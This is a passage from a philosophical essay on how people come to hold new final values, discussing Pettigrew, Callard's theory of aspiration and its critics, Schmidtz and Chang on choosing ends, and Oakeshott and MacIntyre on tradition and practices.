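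If Daniel gives equal weight to his past, present and future selves, having a child scores about 43 and not having one about 53. If he weights them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively, having a child scores 56 and not having one 51. His choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how people should set them.

The rule also requires a common scale across selves, and it is unclear where Daniel could get one. Expected utility theorists measure utility as we measure temperature, on a scale whose zero and units are conventional. Halving all the numbers for Daniel as a father would represent that self's preferences equally well, but having a child would then score about 35 under the second set of weights and lose. Pettigrew discusses this problem at length. He also concedes that his rule can favour different options depending on how finely one describes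 the results, such as whether one lists "adopting Sophie" once or separates adopting an introverted Sophie from adopting an extroverted one, though he argues that he can deal with this.

Even if he can, the rule was not meant to explain how people form new values. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating at first because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But she expects that the job would teach her to value conformity more and would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Aneri could use Pettigrew's rule to decide how much weight to give the values she might come to hold as a police officer. She would get the same answer if she expected to acquire those values by taking a pill.

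### The student who wants to love music

Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for the rationality of such changes in a single decision. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) explains that Callard denies that people who become parents are walking off a cliff. They have usually imagined parenthood for years, spent time with other people's children and tried to learn what their friends find in it. They may decide to go ahead at a particular moment, but it comes in the middle of a much longer process. Callard calls this process aspiration if the person is working to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp.

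Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad, who would be happy to get a good grade without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any way of getting one that did not help her to appreciate music for its own sake. She does not yet appreciate it that way, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end of a symphony, daydreams about sweeping into a concert hall, and pinches herself to stay awake, none of which a music lover would need to do.

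Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she says music is valuable in itself, she overstates her love of it. If she says she wants a good grade, she makes herself sound like Brad. Callard thinks she would also be wrong to give both as separate reasons, the way someone might go to a shop both to buy milk and to get some exercise. Those two reasons together would describe someone who already loved music, and it would be strange for that person to take a class in how to appreciate it.

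Callard's solution is that Jane has a single "proleptic" reason with two faces. The proximate face appeals to Jane as she is now, and includes the grade and the chocolate. The distal face is the value of music as Jane will understand it if she succeeds. Jane acts on this reason knowing that her present idea of what is good about music is inadequate, and hoping to replace it with a better one. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine points out the oddity that Jane is listening to bring about the desire that is supposed to motivate her to listen.

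Callard thinks Jane's case differs from specification, although both involve a vague end that becomes more definite. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided between cards and the theatre still knows why she is finishing her work early, because she could not enjoy either with work left to do. She is uncertain only about the details, whereas Jane's uncertainty extends to everything she does for the sake of music. Jane could say that she bought a bus pass to get to her class, but she could not fully explain why she was taking the class.

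The retired nurse may be in Jane's position when she starts work on the stream, with a sensible plan but no appreciation of what lives under the stones. Suppose another volunteer spends ten minutes crouching over a tray of mayfly larvae, and the nurse crouches beside him and tries to see what he finds so absorbing. She might say she is staying for the company, which would be partly true. On Callard's account, she is also trying to become someone who would look at the larvae alone.

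### Why approval and self-cultivation are not enough

Some philosophers hold that people shape themselves by stepping back and approving or disapproving of what they find in themselves. Harry Frankfurt, for example, distinguished a drug addict who is content to be addicted from one who rejects his own craving. Callard agrees that people do this, but argues that they cannot acquire values this way, because they have to use the values they already have to decide what to approve of.

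Suppose a woman has exactly three values: friendship, honesty and hard work. If she uses all three to judge whether friendship is worth valuing, she assumes part of the answer. She could instead ask whether someone who cared only about honesty and hard work should also care about friendship, but she is not that person, so the answer does not settle what she should value. Checking her values for consistency would only tell her what she ought to value, without making her value it. Callard notes that judging that one ought to believe something may amount to believing it, but judging that one ought to have a feeling does not even tend to produce the feeling.

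People can go further and work on themselves, which Callard calls self-cultivation. A man who values his health joins a gym, expecting that he will gradually become inclined to exercise. He already values the health that this inclination will serve. Similarly, a smoker who resolves to quit has good reason to keep his resolution later, because he made it calmly and knows that craving will distort his judgment.

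Jane has no such advantage over the person she hopes to become. She hears less in a symphony than that person will, so it would be odd if she had the authority to decide what that person should value. The philosopher Joseph Raz compared embracing a goal to making a promise, which gives a person a reason she did not have before. But Callard asks why the person made that promise and not another, which raises the continuity dilemma again.

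Callard is right that approving of a value is different from acquiring one. She is less persuasive about self-cultivation, because people who set out to serve an old value sometimes come to hold a new one. Katsafanas used to detest running, but he tried to make himself enjoy it because he liked being outside, having a challenge and clearing his mind. After a while he came to love running itself, including things he had not noticed before, such as the sense of control he got from keeping going when he was tired. His old values explain why he started, but they did not include this sense of control. So he seems to have acquired a new final end by a process that began as self-cultivation.

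### The later self as the standard

To answer the dilemma, Callard separates two requirements for creating a new self. *S1* is the person before the change, and *S2* is the person after it.

1. Continuity: the standards that apply to one of these selves must depend on the standards that apply to the other.
2. Novelty: *S2* must have at least one value that does not depend on the values of *S1*.

The requirements contradict each other if the later self, *S2*, always depends on the earlier self, *S1*, because then all of *S2*'s values come from *S1*. Callard argues that aspiration reverses this dependence, since *S2* sets the standard and *S1* tries to live up to it. The two selves are connected, so the change is not random, but *S2* can have a value that *S1* lacked.

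Philosophers who agree that standards for actions and intentions are connected already disagree about which comes first. As Callard describes the dispute, some Kantians think that an action is good because the intention behind it is good, while Aristotelians may hold that an intention is good because it comes from the sort of character that leads people to act well.

On Callard's answer, the listener Jane is trying to become determines whether her efforts are going well. Suppose Jane gets through a slow movement by picturing a film to go with it. She might count this as a success, since she stayed awake and rather enjoyed it. But if the later Jane would regard the film as a distraction from the music, the effort went less well than she thought. It may still have been worth making if it led her to listen more closely the next time.

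Callard distinguishes what causes Jane's efforts from the standard by which they succeed or fail, and so denies that the future influences the past. The causes all come before her efforts or at the same time: her inkling that there is something in music, her teacher's encouragement, and the chocolate. Jane's present, imperfect grasp of music causes her to acquire a better one, and she can use the better one to see what was right or wrong in the first. Similarly, a poet may later say that the third line of an early draft was on the right track, judging it by the finished poem, which did not exist when she wrote the line and did not cause her to write it.

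Callard uses this to clarify the comparison with Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea. She contrasts it with the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank. Theseus's ship is supposed to stay the same, so each new plank has to match the old one. But if the sailors on Neurath's boat are turning a rowing boat into a trireme, a plank that fits the old hull may be the wrong one. They have to choose planks that suit a trireme, even though they may have only a hazy idea of what one looks like.

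Callard's account answers the charge that a new value must be either derived or random, because someone who changes under the guidance of an inkling is doing neither. But the account needs more than a later self who approves of the change. If that approval were enough, every thorough indoctrination would be a success, including that of the recruit whom the army taught to value obedience. The account also has trouble with people who give up. If Jane drops the class after a month, there will never be a later Jane who loves music, and it is unclear what would then make it true that she was listening well or badly in the second week.

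One could avoid both problems by saying that music itself sets the standard. Its value exists already, and the later Jane is a better judge only because she hears more of it. Callard replies that pinching oneself is not in itself a way of responding to music. We can see it as a response to music's value only because it is meant to develop into proper listening, so we still have to mention the later Jane. This is a fair point about the pinching, but it does not show that the later Jane is the ultimate source of the standard, since we also need to explain why the later Jane's way of listening is better than that of a Jane who gave up.

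According to Thomason, Callard holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because being a gangster has no value to aspire to. If that is right, an aspirant succeeds only if there was something worth valuing and she has come to see it. Realists about value can easily accept this. Constructivists would have to explain what makes the aspirant's later judgment correct without simply appealing to the fact that she makes it.

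Thomason objects that the view of what people can aspire to is too narrow. Lemmy Kilmister, the singer of Motörhead, said in 1975 that the band would be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". We can imagine them working hard at this, turning up their amplifiers and practising until they could play faster. Thomason thinks it would take some effort to explain what is good about being the dirtiest band, but that philosophers should try to do so without turning it into something more respectable.

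### Do curiosity, interest and trust already explain it?

Several critics accept that people work towards new values but deny that this requires a special kind of reason. Katsafanas points out that reasons often combine without simply adding up. For example, an athlete who looks for strong opponents wants to win, but he also wants a real chance of losing. If he only wanted difficulty, he could put stones in his socks, and if he only wanted to win, he could play against children. Nobody concludes that he has a mysterious reason with two faces. Katsafanas also doesn't think it unusual that Jane cannot fully explain what she is doing. A man can argue intentionally with a friend about who was at fault, yet be unaware of the old jealousy that keeps him arguing.

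Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard makes the music student puzzling by forgetting that she already has a partial grasp of music. A real student might have heard a piece that moved her, or one that baffled and intrigued her, or she might have noticed that her friends get far more out of concerts than she does. She can then say that music interests her and she wants to learn more, which is a good reason for a learner, even though an accomplished listener would give a different one. If her enthusiasm fails, she can try to recover the frame of mind that made her sign up, or she may find that she isn't very interested after all. Wolfson thinks that Callard's student, by contrast, hardly wants to listen to music but believes she ought to appreciate it and feels bad that she doesn't. If so, her reason is dissatisfaction with herself, which is also ordinary.

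Callard might reply that she describes the student that way because aspirants, in her view, are more concerned with themselves than they should be. A learner has to divide her attention between the music and how well she is attending to it. Wolfson thinks this misdescribes what it is like to become absorbed in something. He also thinks it gets friendship wrong, which Callard counts as an object of aspiration, since people could hardly make friends without responding to each other's feelings. Both descriptions probably fit some people. A beginner at the piano often watches her own fingers, but she stops when things go well.

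We can test the critics' claim by asking what each ordinary motive would lead Jane to do. Suppose she is merely curious about what people enjoy in string quartets. She would go to a concert, and she might keep going for a while, because she may have to enjoy a quartet herself to find out what there is to enjoy. But once she had found out, her curiosity would be satisfied and she could stop. Jane wants music to be part of her life, so curiosity is not enough.

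Interest does better because it can grow as she listens. It explains most of what she does, but not why she keeps listening on evenings when the music bores her. Trust can explain that. If a friend whose judgment she respects has told her that the late quartets are worth the trouble, she has a good reason to continue even when she hears nothing of value in them. Trust does not explain why she chose music when her friend also recommends opera, chess and cold-water swimming, but interest can.

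Together, ordinary motives explain Jane's behaviour quite well. Callard objects that if we break aspiration up like this, each small action would have its own reason, and Jane would not have aimed at the change in her values at the end. But Jane can aim at that change under a description she already understands, such as hearing what her friend hears. People often look for things they can describe only indirectly, as when a detective looks for whoever stole the silver. Callard has therefore not shown that Jane needs a new kind of reason to start or keep going.

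Callard's account is stronger on how to assess what Jane achieves. Jane might come to enjoy concerts for the hush, the clothes and the drinks in the interval, and conclude that this was what her friend had meant. Her curiosity would be satisfied, her interest strong and her trust in her friend undiminished. Yet she would have missed something, and her motives would not show what it was. To say that she stopped too soon, we need a standard that goes beyond what she wanted or understood at the start. Callard bases this standard on the listener Jane could have become, but it could also be based on the music or the friend's experience of it.

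The critics' explanation does not help those who deny that people can reason their way to new ends. Even if Katsafanas came to love running for ordinary reasons, he did so by deliberately trying to. His earlier desires supported the attempt, but they did not include a love of running or guarantee that he would develop one. If the critics are right, new ends are easier to explain than Callard thought, because people can reach them with reasons that philosophers already recognised.

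It is harder to know how common such changes are. Thomason gives the example of someone who starts getting up early because she has no other time to exercise, finds that she gets more work done, and realises one day that she has become a morning person. She can say what is good about early mornings, but she never set out to value them. Thomason suspects that academics, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how often people change by aspiring. She also doubts that aspirants can always tell that they are aspiring. A beginner at yoga may not know whether she is starting to feel relaxed or only telling herself that she is. Callard rightly insists that trying differs from pretending, but a person may need years to find out which she was doing.

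### Aspiring without a teacher

Callard thinks other people play a larger part in aspiration than in most kinds of achievement. A patient relies on a doctor's knowledge, but she already knows that she wants to be cured, and she doesn't need to learn medicine herself. Jane relies on her teacher to help her understand what she wants. She can't leave that understanding to the teacher, because her aim is to acquire it herself. Callard compares Jane to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who leans on a helper less and less as she learns to balance.

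Such help is compatible with rational authorship as long as the learner can eventually do without it. It may not work if she becomes attached to the helper rather than to what she is learning to value. Callard treats Alcibiades, the ambitious politician in Plato's *Symposium*, as an aspirant because Socrates makes him ashamed of the life he leads. Wolfson replies that Alcibiades mostly seems to be pursuing Socrates, not philosophy. Whenever he is away from Socrates, he goes back to his old ways. If Jane listened to quartets only with her teacher and never thought of them otherwise, we might similarly say that she cared mostly about her teacher, not the music.

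Not every aspirant probably needs a teacher. Wolfson mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues singer who was so taken with the music of Tuva, in southern Siberia, that he taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language. He later travelled to Tuva. Pena shows that a person can do much of the work alone. But he had other people's music to listen to, so he could compare his voice with theirs and hear where it fell short.

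The value Pena acquired was therefore new to him, though others had held it before. The same is true of nearly all Callard's examples. Katsafanas observes that her aspirants always have models to learn from, and she does not seem to consider anyone who aspires to appreciate something that nobody else values. Callard's answer to the continuity dilemma does not strictly require a model, because the later self could set the standard even if she were the first person to hold the value. But models help in practice. Jane can check her progress against people who already love music, and their enjoyment is good evidence that there is something in it to appreciate.

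A person with no model would have much less to go on. She could still be interested and notice whether her interest grew. For some aims, she could judge her progress from the work itself, as Motörhead could hear whether they were getting louder. But they could not learn by listening whether loudness was worth a life's work. She would have nobody to trust about the worth of her own pursuit, and her friends might reasonably think she was wasting her time. If her inkling of its value was too weak to keep her going, she would have to give up or simply decide that it would matter to her.

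## Making something an end by choosing it

People fairly often simply decide that something will matter. They take up a subject or a cause without being sure that it deserves their commitment, and twenty years later they would hate to give it up. Philosophers disagree about how much the will contributes to this. Schmidtz (2008) defends the most cautious claim in *Choosing Ends*, that a person can have good reason to acquire some final end even before she knows which. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that when a person's reasons leave a choice open, she can create a new reason by committing herself to one of the options. Korsgaard, Nietzsche and Sartre went further, in different ways, and held that things have value only because people choose or value them.

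### Settling on a career

Schmidtz imagines a teenager called Kate who wants to settle on a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She concludes that surgery would give her the career she wants. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Finding someone to marry is another example. Kate uses ordinary means-end reasoning to choose surgery, but if she goes on to practise it for its own sake, that reasoning has led her to a new final end.

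It may seem that surgery must then be a mere means, since Kate chose it in order to have a career. Schmidtz replies that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. A young academic might encourage her own love of writing because universities employ people who write, and still want to write after she retires. In Kate's case, the change would go like this:

1. As a teenager, she is trying to settle on a career, and surgery is one way of doing so.
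2. When she decides on surgery, she achieves that goal, so it is no longer something for her to pursue. She can still value having a career, just as a driver values his parked car but has to chase it only if the brake fails.
3. She now has goals that belong to surgery, such as getting through medical school. If she had wanted only prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But her wish to settle on a career can disappear without taking her reason with it.

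The third step shows that surgery can outlast Kate's purpose in choosing it. For surgery to be a final end, she must also care about it for itself, and Schmidtz thinks people usually grow into such devotion gradually. He illustrates the result with a case in which Kate was once looking for somebody to love, married, and then lost her husband in a car accident. If he were only a means of having somebody to love, she could go back to looking. Instead she grieves for him in particular, and at first she can't accept anybody else in his place.

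Kate is to a fair degree the author of her devotion to surgery, though less than if she had reasoned directly to the conclusion that surgery was worth loving. A sceptic could say of her, as of Daniel and his daughter, that she made a rational choice and the devotion happened to her afterwards. But she wanted to become devoted to something, and she could choose surgery partly because she expected to find it absorbing. She can also help the devotion grow, by seeking out difficult cases or good colleagues, and change course if it doesn't.

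Wanting a career does not tell Kate which one to choose. Schmidtz suggests several considerations, all bearing on how much an end would give her to live for. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends can't stand to hear it, so it will never give her the sense of competence that medicine can. An end can also be too easy. Building model ships would lose its point if each took only a moment. If these considerations don't settle the matter, she should at some point pick something and hope to grow into it, because having no career is worse than having any of those she is considering.

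Kate's reasoning still starts from a wish she did not choose. Schmidtz tries to give her a reason for that wish too, by arranging her ends in a circle. She chooses surgery to have a career, and she wants a career to have something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and she needs to survive to practise surgery. She began with only an instinct for survival, but now she also has a reason to survive. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building.

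This describes well how someone could come to have a full life after starting with very little. It is less convincing as a justification, because a man who devotes himself to a feud with his neighbour also has something to live for, and his reasons form the same kind of circle as Kate's. Schmidtz says he is defending the rationality of choosing an end, not of the end itself. A follower of Hume could therefore accept nearly everything he says, but would have to admit that reasoning about means can give a person new final ends, and that her earlier ends supported acquiring one without determining which.

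### Committing oneself when reasons run out

The retired nurse also has a maieutic end, since she wants to find some good to do. When her scores for the hospice garden and the stream tied, Schmidtz would have advised her to pick one, but Chang thinks she could do more than pick.

Chang asks us to imagine a woman in an on-and-off relationship with Harry, who is in hospital under heavy sedation. His bedpan is full and there are no nurses about. Before she commits herself to him, she sees this as the nurses' problem, but afterwards she may see it as a reason to empty the bedpan herself. On Chang's view, to commit herself to Harry is to will that his interests be reasons for her, as if to say "Let this be a reason!" Chang compares this to giving a word a meaning. If a teacher decides that "glig" will mean clearly written, interesting and insightful, it means that when she uses it.

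People can also commit themselves to projects, such as writing a book or saving the whales. This differs from making a promise because nobody else has to know about it. It also differs from having an emotion. Chang allows that an unhappy wife might remain committed to a husband she despises and has no desire to help. If so, the nurse could commit herself to the stream before she felt anything for it, and its condition would then give her a reason to turn up on a wet Monday.

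Chang restricts this power to cases where a person's other, "given" reasons have run out. This happens, for example, when two options are "on a par", which *Hard Choices* (2017) explains as comparable, but neither better nor equally good. The garden and the stream may be on a par. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better biscuit at the garden should settle the matter, but it wouldn't. If they are on a par, the nurse can create a reason that settles the choice. Reasons also run out, in Chang's sense, when they favour one option but it is indeterminate by how much. Suppose Harry needs a kidney, and the woman he asks is a cancer researcher who is close to developing a vaccine and would lose her edge if she had the operation. By committing herself to him, she can create a reason to donate, but it cannot outweigh her stronger reasons to keep her kidney.

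The nurse may not need a new reason. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay discusses Ann, who likes vanilla ice cream and detests chocolate, although neither is objectively better. Kay argues that when Ann's judgments about reasons don't decide the matter, rationality permits her to choose what she favours, without turning her liking into a reason. The nurse might similarly choose the stream because it appeals to her. This account is simpler than Chang's and probably explains most choices like Ann's. But it doesn't explain why the nurse would feel bound to the stream in February, when the garden's heated greenhouse appealed to her more.

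Chang can explain this only if commitments bind people. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, doubts that Chang's account allows them to. If the nurse's will created the reason and can also withdraw it, she may have ended her commitment when she stays in bed, and it is hard to see how she could ever fail to live up to it. Chang points out that other people may have come to rely on her, but their reliance gives her a different kind of reason. Schaab proposes that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable, and so have obligations to themselves.

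Chang has a partial answer, because she treats how things strike a person as a sign of whether a commitment persists. If the nurse stays in bed but still sees the dirty stream as a reason to get up, she has failed to act on a commitment she still has. If it no longer strikes her as a reason, the commitment has lapsed. The nurse can therefore fail to keep her commitment, but she can still release herself from it whenever she likes. That may be right for a hobby, but most people expect a vocation to be more binding.

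### Does choosing give things their value?

Chang thinks that only some reasons come from the will, and that others, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, do not. Philosophers who give the will a larger role often start from Immanuel Kant. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that other people can force me to do things that serve their ends but cannot force me to make something my own end. A sergeant can make a conscript march, for example, but not care about victory. Setting an end is therefore a free act. Kant still thought that morality requires everyone to adopt certain ends, including the happiness of others, and he did not conclude that whatever people choose is good.

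Korsgaard built on Kant's idea to argue that rational choice gives things value. When someone chooses a thing for a reason, she treats it as good. But most things are good only because they matter to somebody, and desire alone can't make them good, since a person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. So the thing's value must come from her rational choice. If her choice can give things value, she must value her own capacity to choose and, Korsgaard argued, the same capacity in everyone else. On this account, people give their ends value but cannot give it to just anything.

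Friedrich Nietzsche also thought that people give things their value, but he objected to laws that bind everyone alike. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, he described a spirit that begins as a camel, loaded with inherited values. It becomes a lion, which can refuse those values but cannot yet create others, and finally a child, which can create new ones. Nietzsche thought few people get that far. He also doubted that people have a will separate from their drives that decides between them, so he would not have expected anyone to create a value just by deciding to.

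Sartre thought that everyone, gifted or not, has to invent values. He told a student torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French that he was free and had to choose. The student could not decide by asking whether he loved his mother enough to stay, because Sartre thought that only staying would prove that he did. But the student did not invent his options, which came from his mother and the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that so definite a question implies he had already reflected on the alternatives. He had to invent only the priority of one over the other.

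Choosing an end could therefore make it valuable without the end being new. If Korsgaard is right, a man who has always liked fishing makes his fishing valuable by rationally choosing it, but he doesn't come to want anything new. Nietzsche went further, since the child in his parable is supposed to create values that nobody handed down. But the parable doesn't explain how anyone gets from refusing old values to holding new ones. Kate's story gives the will a much smaller role and tells us more about how she acquired an end.

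### Could any whim justify itself?

If people can create reasons by willing, it seems that they can justify anything. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles on his bathroom floor by ninety degrees. The floor will look and work exactly as it did before. Suppose that intending an end gives a person reason to take the means to it. Then:

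1. White has reason to tear up the tiles, to rotate them and to fix them down again.
2. Doing all three is the same thing as achieving his end.
3. So a pointless decision has given him reason to carry out that very decision.

White adds that people should be able to compare their options before they decide. If choosing an option could itself give them reasons for it, they would have to know what they were going to choose before they could tell what they had most reason to do.

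This hardly affects Schmidtz, because Kate's reason for choosing surgery is a wish she already had. But it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all reasons come from the will. Chang reports a version of it that G. A. Cohen raised against Korsgaard, in which a Mafioso wills himself a reason to shoot off a rival's kneecaps. Korsgaard replied that if the Mafioso thought hard enough about why his code matters, he would see that he was committed to valuing humanity in general and had to give up being a Mafioso. Chang thinks that attempts to derive such limits from the form of rational willing alone have failed. Even if they succeeded, they would not rule out rotating the tiles, because a man who rotates his own tiles disrespects nobody and everyone else could do the same without contradiction.

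Chang's restriction excludes both. The Mafioso has stronger given reasons not to shoot, and no act of will can reverse them. White likewise has stronger reasons to spend his weekend on something else than to rearrange his floor to no effect. But the restriction still allows some whims to create reasons. Suppose a plumber has to lift the tiles anyway, and White must put them back either rotated or as they were. Both options are now eligible, so on Chang's view he could commit himself to rotating them and thereby have a reason to do so. This seems harmless, though it would be odd to admire him for it.

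Schaab gives a less harmless example. A woman's reasons leave her free to choose between banking and painting. She wills the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be her reason for becoming a banker. Banking is a permissible career, but this is an ugly reason for choosing it, so it is not enough to restrict which options people may commit themselves to. Chang does require that a consideration be the sort of thing that could count in favour of the action; red shoes, for example, normally cannot be a reason to donate a kidney. Schaab objects that we cannot know this from logic alone, and that Chang must be relying on prior beliefs about what counts as a reason for what.

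White argues that a choice can matter without creating reasons from nothing. In his example, he can spend a free afternoon with his friend Gilly, north of the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worthwhile, but he has no reason to cross the river unless he is going to see Gilly. White's solution is that people have reason to take the means to an eligible end *for the sake of* that end. The reason comes from what is good about seeing Gilly, but he acts on it only if he crosses the river in order to see her. In the same way, the nurse has reason to buy waders for the sake of restoring the stream, but if she chooses the garden, she has no use for them. On this view, her choice determines which good reasons she acts on, but the stream had to be worth restoring before she chose it.

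### Where the eligible options come from

These replies depend on a set of eligible ends that the person choosing did not determine. If upbringing and custom determine the set, the person only selects among inherited ends, and instrumentalists need to concede very little.

Chang would deny that inheritance makes an option eligible. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) argues that the rules of a social practice give people reasons only if something independent justifies those rules. Murderous thieves have a rule against informing on each other, but it gives them no reason to keep silent. Chang calls reasons "given" if they hold regardless of what we will. A person's parents may never have noticed some of these reasons. Even if the nurse's whole family had thought streams beneath their attention, the stream could still have been worth restoring. A reason that nobody taught her is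 not inherited, even if she did not create it.

But a person can commit herself only to something that occurs to her, and here inheritance has more influence. Schmidtz acknowledges that culture largely determines which ends people can choose. Playing chess is a possible career only where someone will pay for it, and nobody can look for a spouse in a society without marriage. (Joseph Raz has made a similar argument about eligible options in general.)

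The list also changes as a person acts on it. When Kate was fifteen, she could choose surgery, but she could not choose to spend ten years improving one operation, because she did not know that it existed or why anyone would want to improve it. If she had become an astronaut instead, she would have met other possibilities and learned to judge them by other standards. Two sisters with the same upbringing could therefore end up with conceptions of the good that neither could have explained to the other at fifteen. Their inheritance would help explain where they began, but would not be enough to explain the conceptions they ended up with.

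Even so, other surgeons would have taught Kate most of what she needed to know to find that operation worth ten years of her life. To tell whether she added anything of her own, we would need to know how much a profession, or any other shared practice, settles in advance for the people who join it.

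## What tradition and shared practices supply

A trainee surgeon joins an activity that other people have already organised. They built the operating theatres, named the parts of the body and worked out what counts as a clean incision. A sceptic about new ends could say that everyone is in the trainee's position, and make three separate claims:

1. Tradition supplies the options. Nobody can become a surgeon where nobody performs operations. The Hegel scholar Robert Pippin holds a general version of this claim. According to *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems*, he thinks we can explain a person's preferences only by referring to a background that makes some options meaningful to her, and that institutions provide this background.
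2. Tradition supplies the concepts in which people describe their options. *Tradition and the Deliberative Turn* (2023), which draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, argues that particular customs and habits always inform what people mean by their moral words. People even learn the inclination to deliberate about the common good by taking part in an inherited way of life.
3. Tradition supplies the standards for judging the options. The trainee can't tell a good operation from a lucky one until other surgeons have taught her how.

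One of these claims can be true of a person when another is not. The retired nurse could have dug in a stream in any century, but she could not have wanted to restore its ecosystem before anyone had the concept of an ecosystem. Even with the option and the concept, she needs a way to tell whether the stream is recovering, and she learned from other volunteers that mayfly larvae are a good sign. The claim about standards is the strongest challenge to the possibility of new ends, because someone who invents a new option and a new name for it might still judge it exactly as her parents would have.

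### Ideals as abridgements

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that people depend on tradition even when they think they are acting on ideals they worked out for themselves. He called his opponents rationalists. Falck complained in *Romanticism in Politics* that this term covered virtually any philosophy that sets goals in advance and pursues them against traditional, unreflective ways of behaving.

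In his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, Oakeshott compared an ideal to a cookery book. Somebody who already knew how to cook wrote part of that knowledge down, although a person who had never seen anyone cook might suppose that cooking starts with the book. The book is useful only to readers who already know roughly what to do in a kitchen. He argued that ideals likewise abridge an existing way of acting. Oakeshott thought the French revolutionaries had adopted a summary of rights that the English had built up over centuries of everyday practice, although the revolutionaries believed that reason had revealed the rights of man to them.

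People who follow an ideal also fill in what it omits, often without noticing. In another essay, Oakeshott discussed the Victorians who designed bloomers as rational dress for women cyclists. They were looking for something an English girl could decently wear on a bicycle in the 1880s, although they thought they had considered only the human body and the bicycle. Those two considerations alone should have led them to shorts.

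Oakeshott thought that traditions change. He described politics as the "pursuit of intimations", a phrase that drew so much criticism that he published a reply in 1962 (Fuller 2023). He meant that existing arrangements hint at something they do not yet include. His example was votes for women. English society had come to treat women as full members in most other important respects, so it no longer made sense to exclude them from voting. Oakeshott thought this was the only good argument for the change, and that appeals to natural rights were irrelevant.

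This explains how a new end can grow out of an old practice, but a practice usually suggests several ways to continue it. An opponent of votes for women could have pointed out that women did not sit on juries either, and concluded that denying them the vote was consistent with existing practice. Someone has to choose which suggestion to follow, because the tradition does not determine the choice.

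Abridging a practice into an ideal leaves out exceptions as well as know-how, and this counts against Oakeshott. English practice had given rights to particular classes of people, but the French declaration of 1789 was too general to list who was excluded. Two years later, the playwright Olympe de Gouges published a matching declaration for women. She could demand more than any existing practice allowed partly because the ideal was much less detailed than the practice. People can therefore use an ideal to criticise what they do, even if every ideal begins as a summary of it.

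### The child who plays chess for sweets

Much of the know-how that a summary omits concerns what makes an activity worth doing. In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described how people acquire it. He defined a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own goods, which people obtain by trying to meet those standards. Farming and architecture are practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

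MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn it but badly wants sweets. He offers the child sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and he plays just well enough to make winning difficult but possible. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But in time he may come to enjoy analysing a position or outwitting his opponent, and then cheating would spoil the game for him.

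The sweets are what MacIntyre called an external good, because the child could get them in other ways. The goods the child finds in analysing and outwitting are internal to chess. Only chess or a similar game can provide them, and people who have never played cannot judge them.

The child resembles Jane, who promised herself chocolate for listening to symphonies. But Jane wanted to love music, whereas only the adult wanted the child to love chess. The child has a new final end, but he did much less than Jane to bring it about. Millions of people had that end before him, and he acquired it by submitting to standards he had not chosen, as MacIntyre thought everyone who enters a practice must. A beginner who trusts his own judgment of his opening moves as much as a grandmaster's will not learn much.

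MacIntyre's definition of a practice also says that people who pursue excellence in one extend their conception of its ends and goods, so practices can produce new ends even though they look like a perfect case of inheritance. One of his examples was Western portraiture. Medieval painters made icons, and fifteenth-century painters made faces that looked like particular people. Rembrandt combined the two into a kind of icon that had previously been inconceivable, so although he needed teachers, none of them could have taught him to aim at it.

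### When a tradition fails by its own standards

Rembrandt was working in a flourishing practice. MacIntyre also wanted to explain how people can reason when their inherited standards stop working. He regarded a tradition as a long argument about what is good, so some disagreement is normal. In a crisis, though, its members can no longer settle their disagreements by their usual methods, and each attempt to solve a problem exposes another. They then need new concepts, and MacIntyre held that a successful new scheme has to meet three conditions:

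1. It solves the problems that had defeated the tradition.
2. It explains why the tradition could not solve them before.
3. It preserves some fundamental continuity with what members of the tradition already believed.

The history of monasticism provides a rough illustration. The Cistercians set out in 1098 to live more simply than other monks. They worked hard, spent little and grew rich, partly by selling wool. Stricter discipline would only have made them richer. In the early thirteenth century, Francis of Assisi and his followers adopted a different conception of poverty, according to which the order itself should own nothing and the friars should live by working and begging. This addressed the problem, since a community without property cannot accumulate it. It also explained the earlier failure, because the old rules had stopped individual monks from owning things but had not stopped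 monasteries. And the friars still aimed to live as Christ had lived. Dependence on strangers was now a constituent of a holy life and no longer just a misfortune. (The Franciscans soon had difficulties with property themselves.)

MacIntyre argued that nobody could derive the new scheme from the old beliefs, because it is richer than they were, so somebody has to invent it. This is a good reply to the continuity dilemma. The standards of a tradition can determine what would count as a solution to its problems without already containing one, just as a job advertisement can set conditions for the successful candidate without identifying the person.

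The second condition restricts innovation the most. Giving up on poverty and enjoying the wool money would also have ended the Cistercians' embarrassment. But a monk who proposed this would not have explained why men who were trying to be poor kept getting rich, so the others would have had little reason to think he understood what had gone wrong. A new end supported by such an explanation has a better claim to be the product of reasoning than one people adopt because they are tired of the old one.

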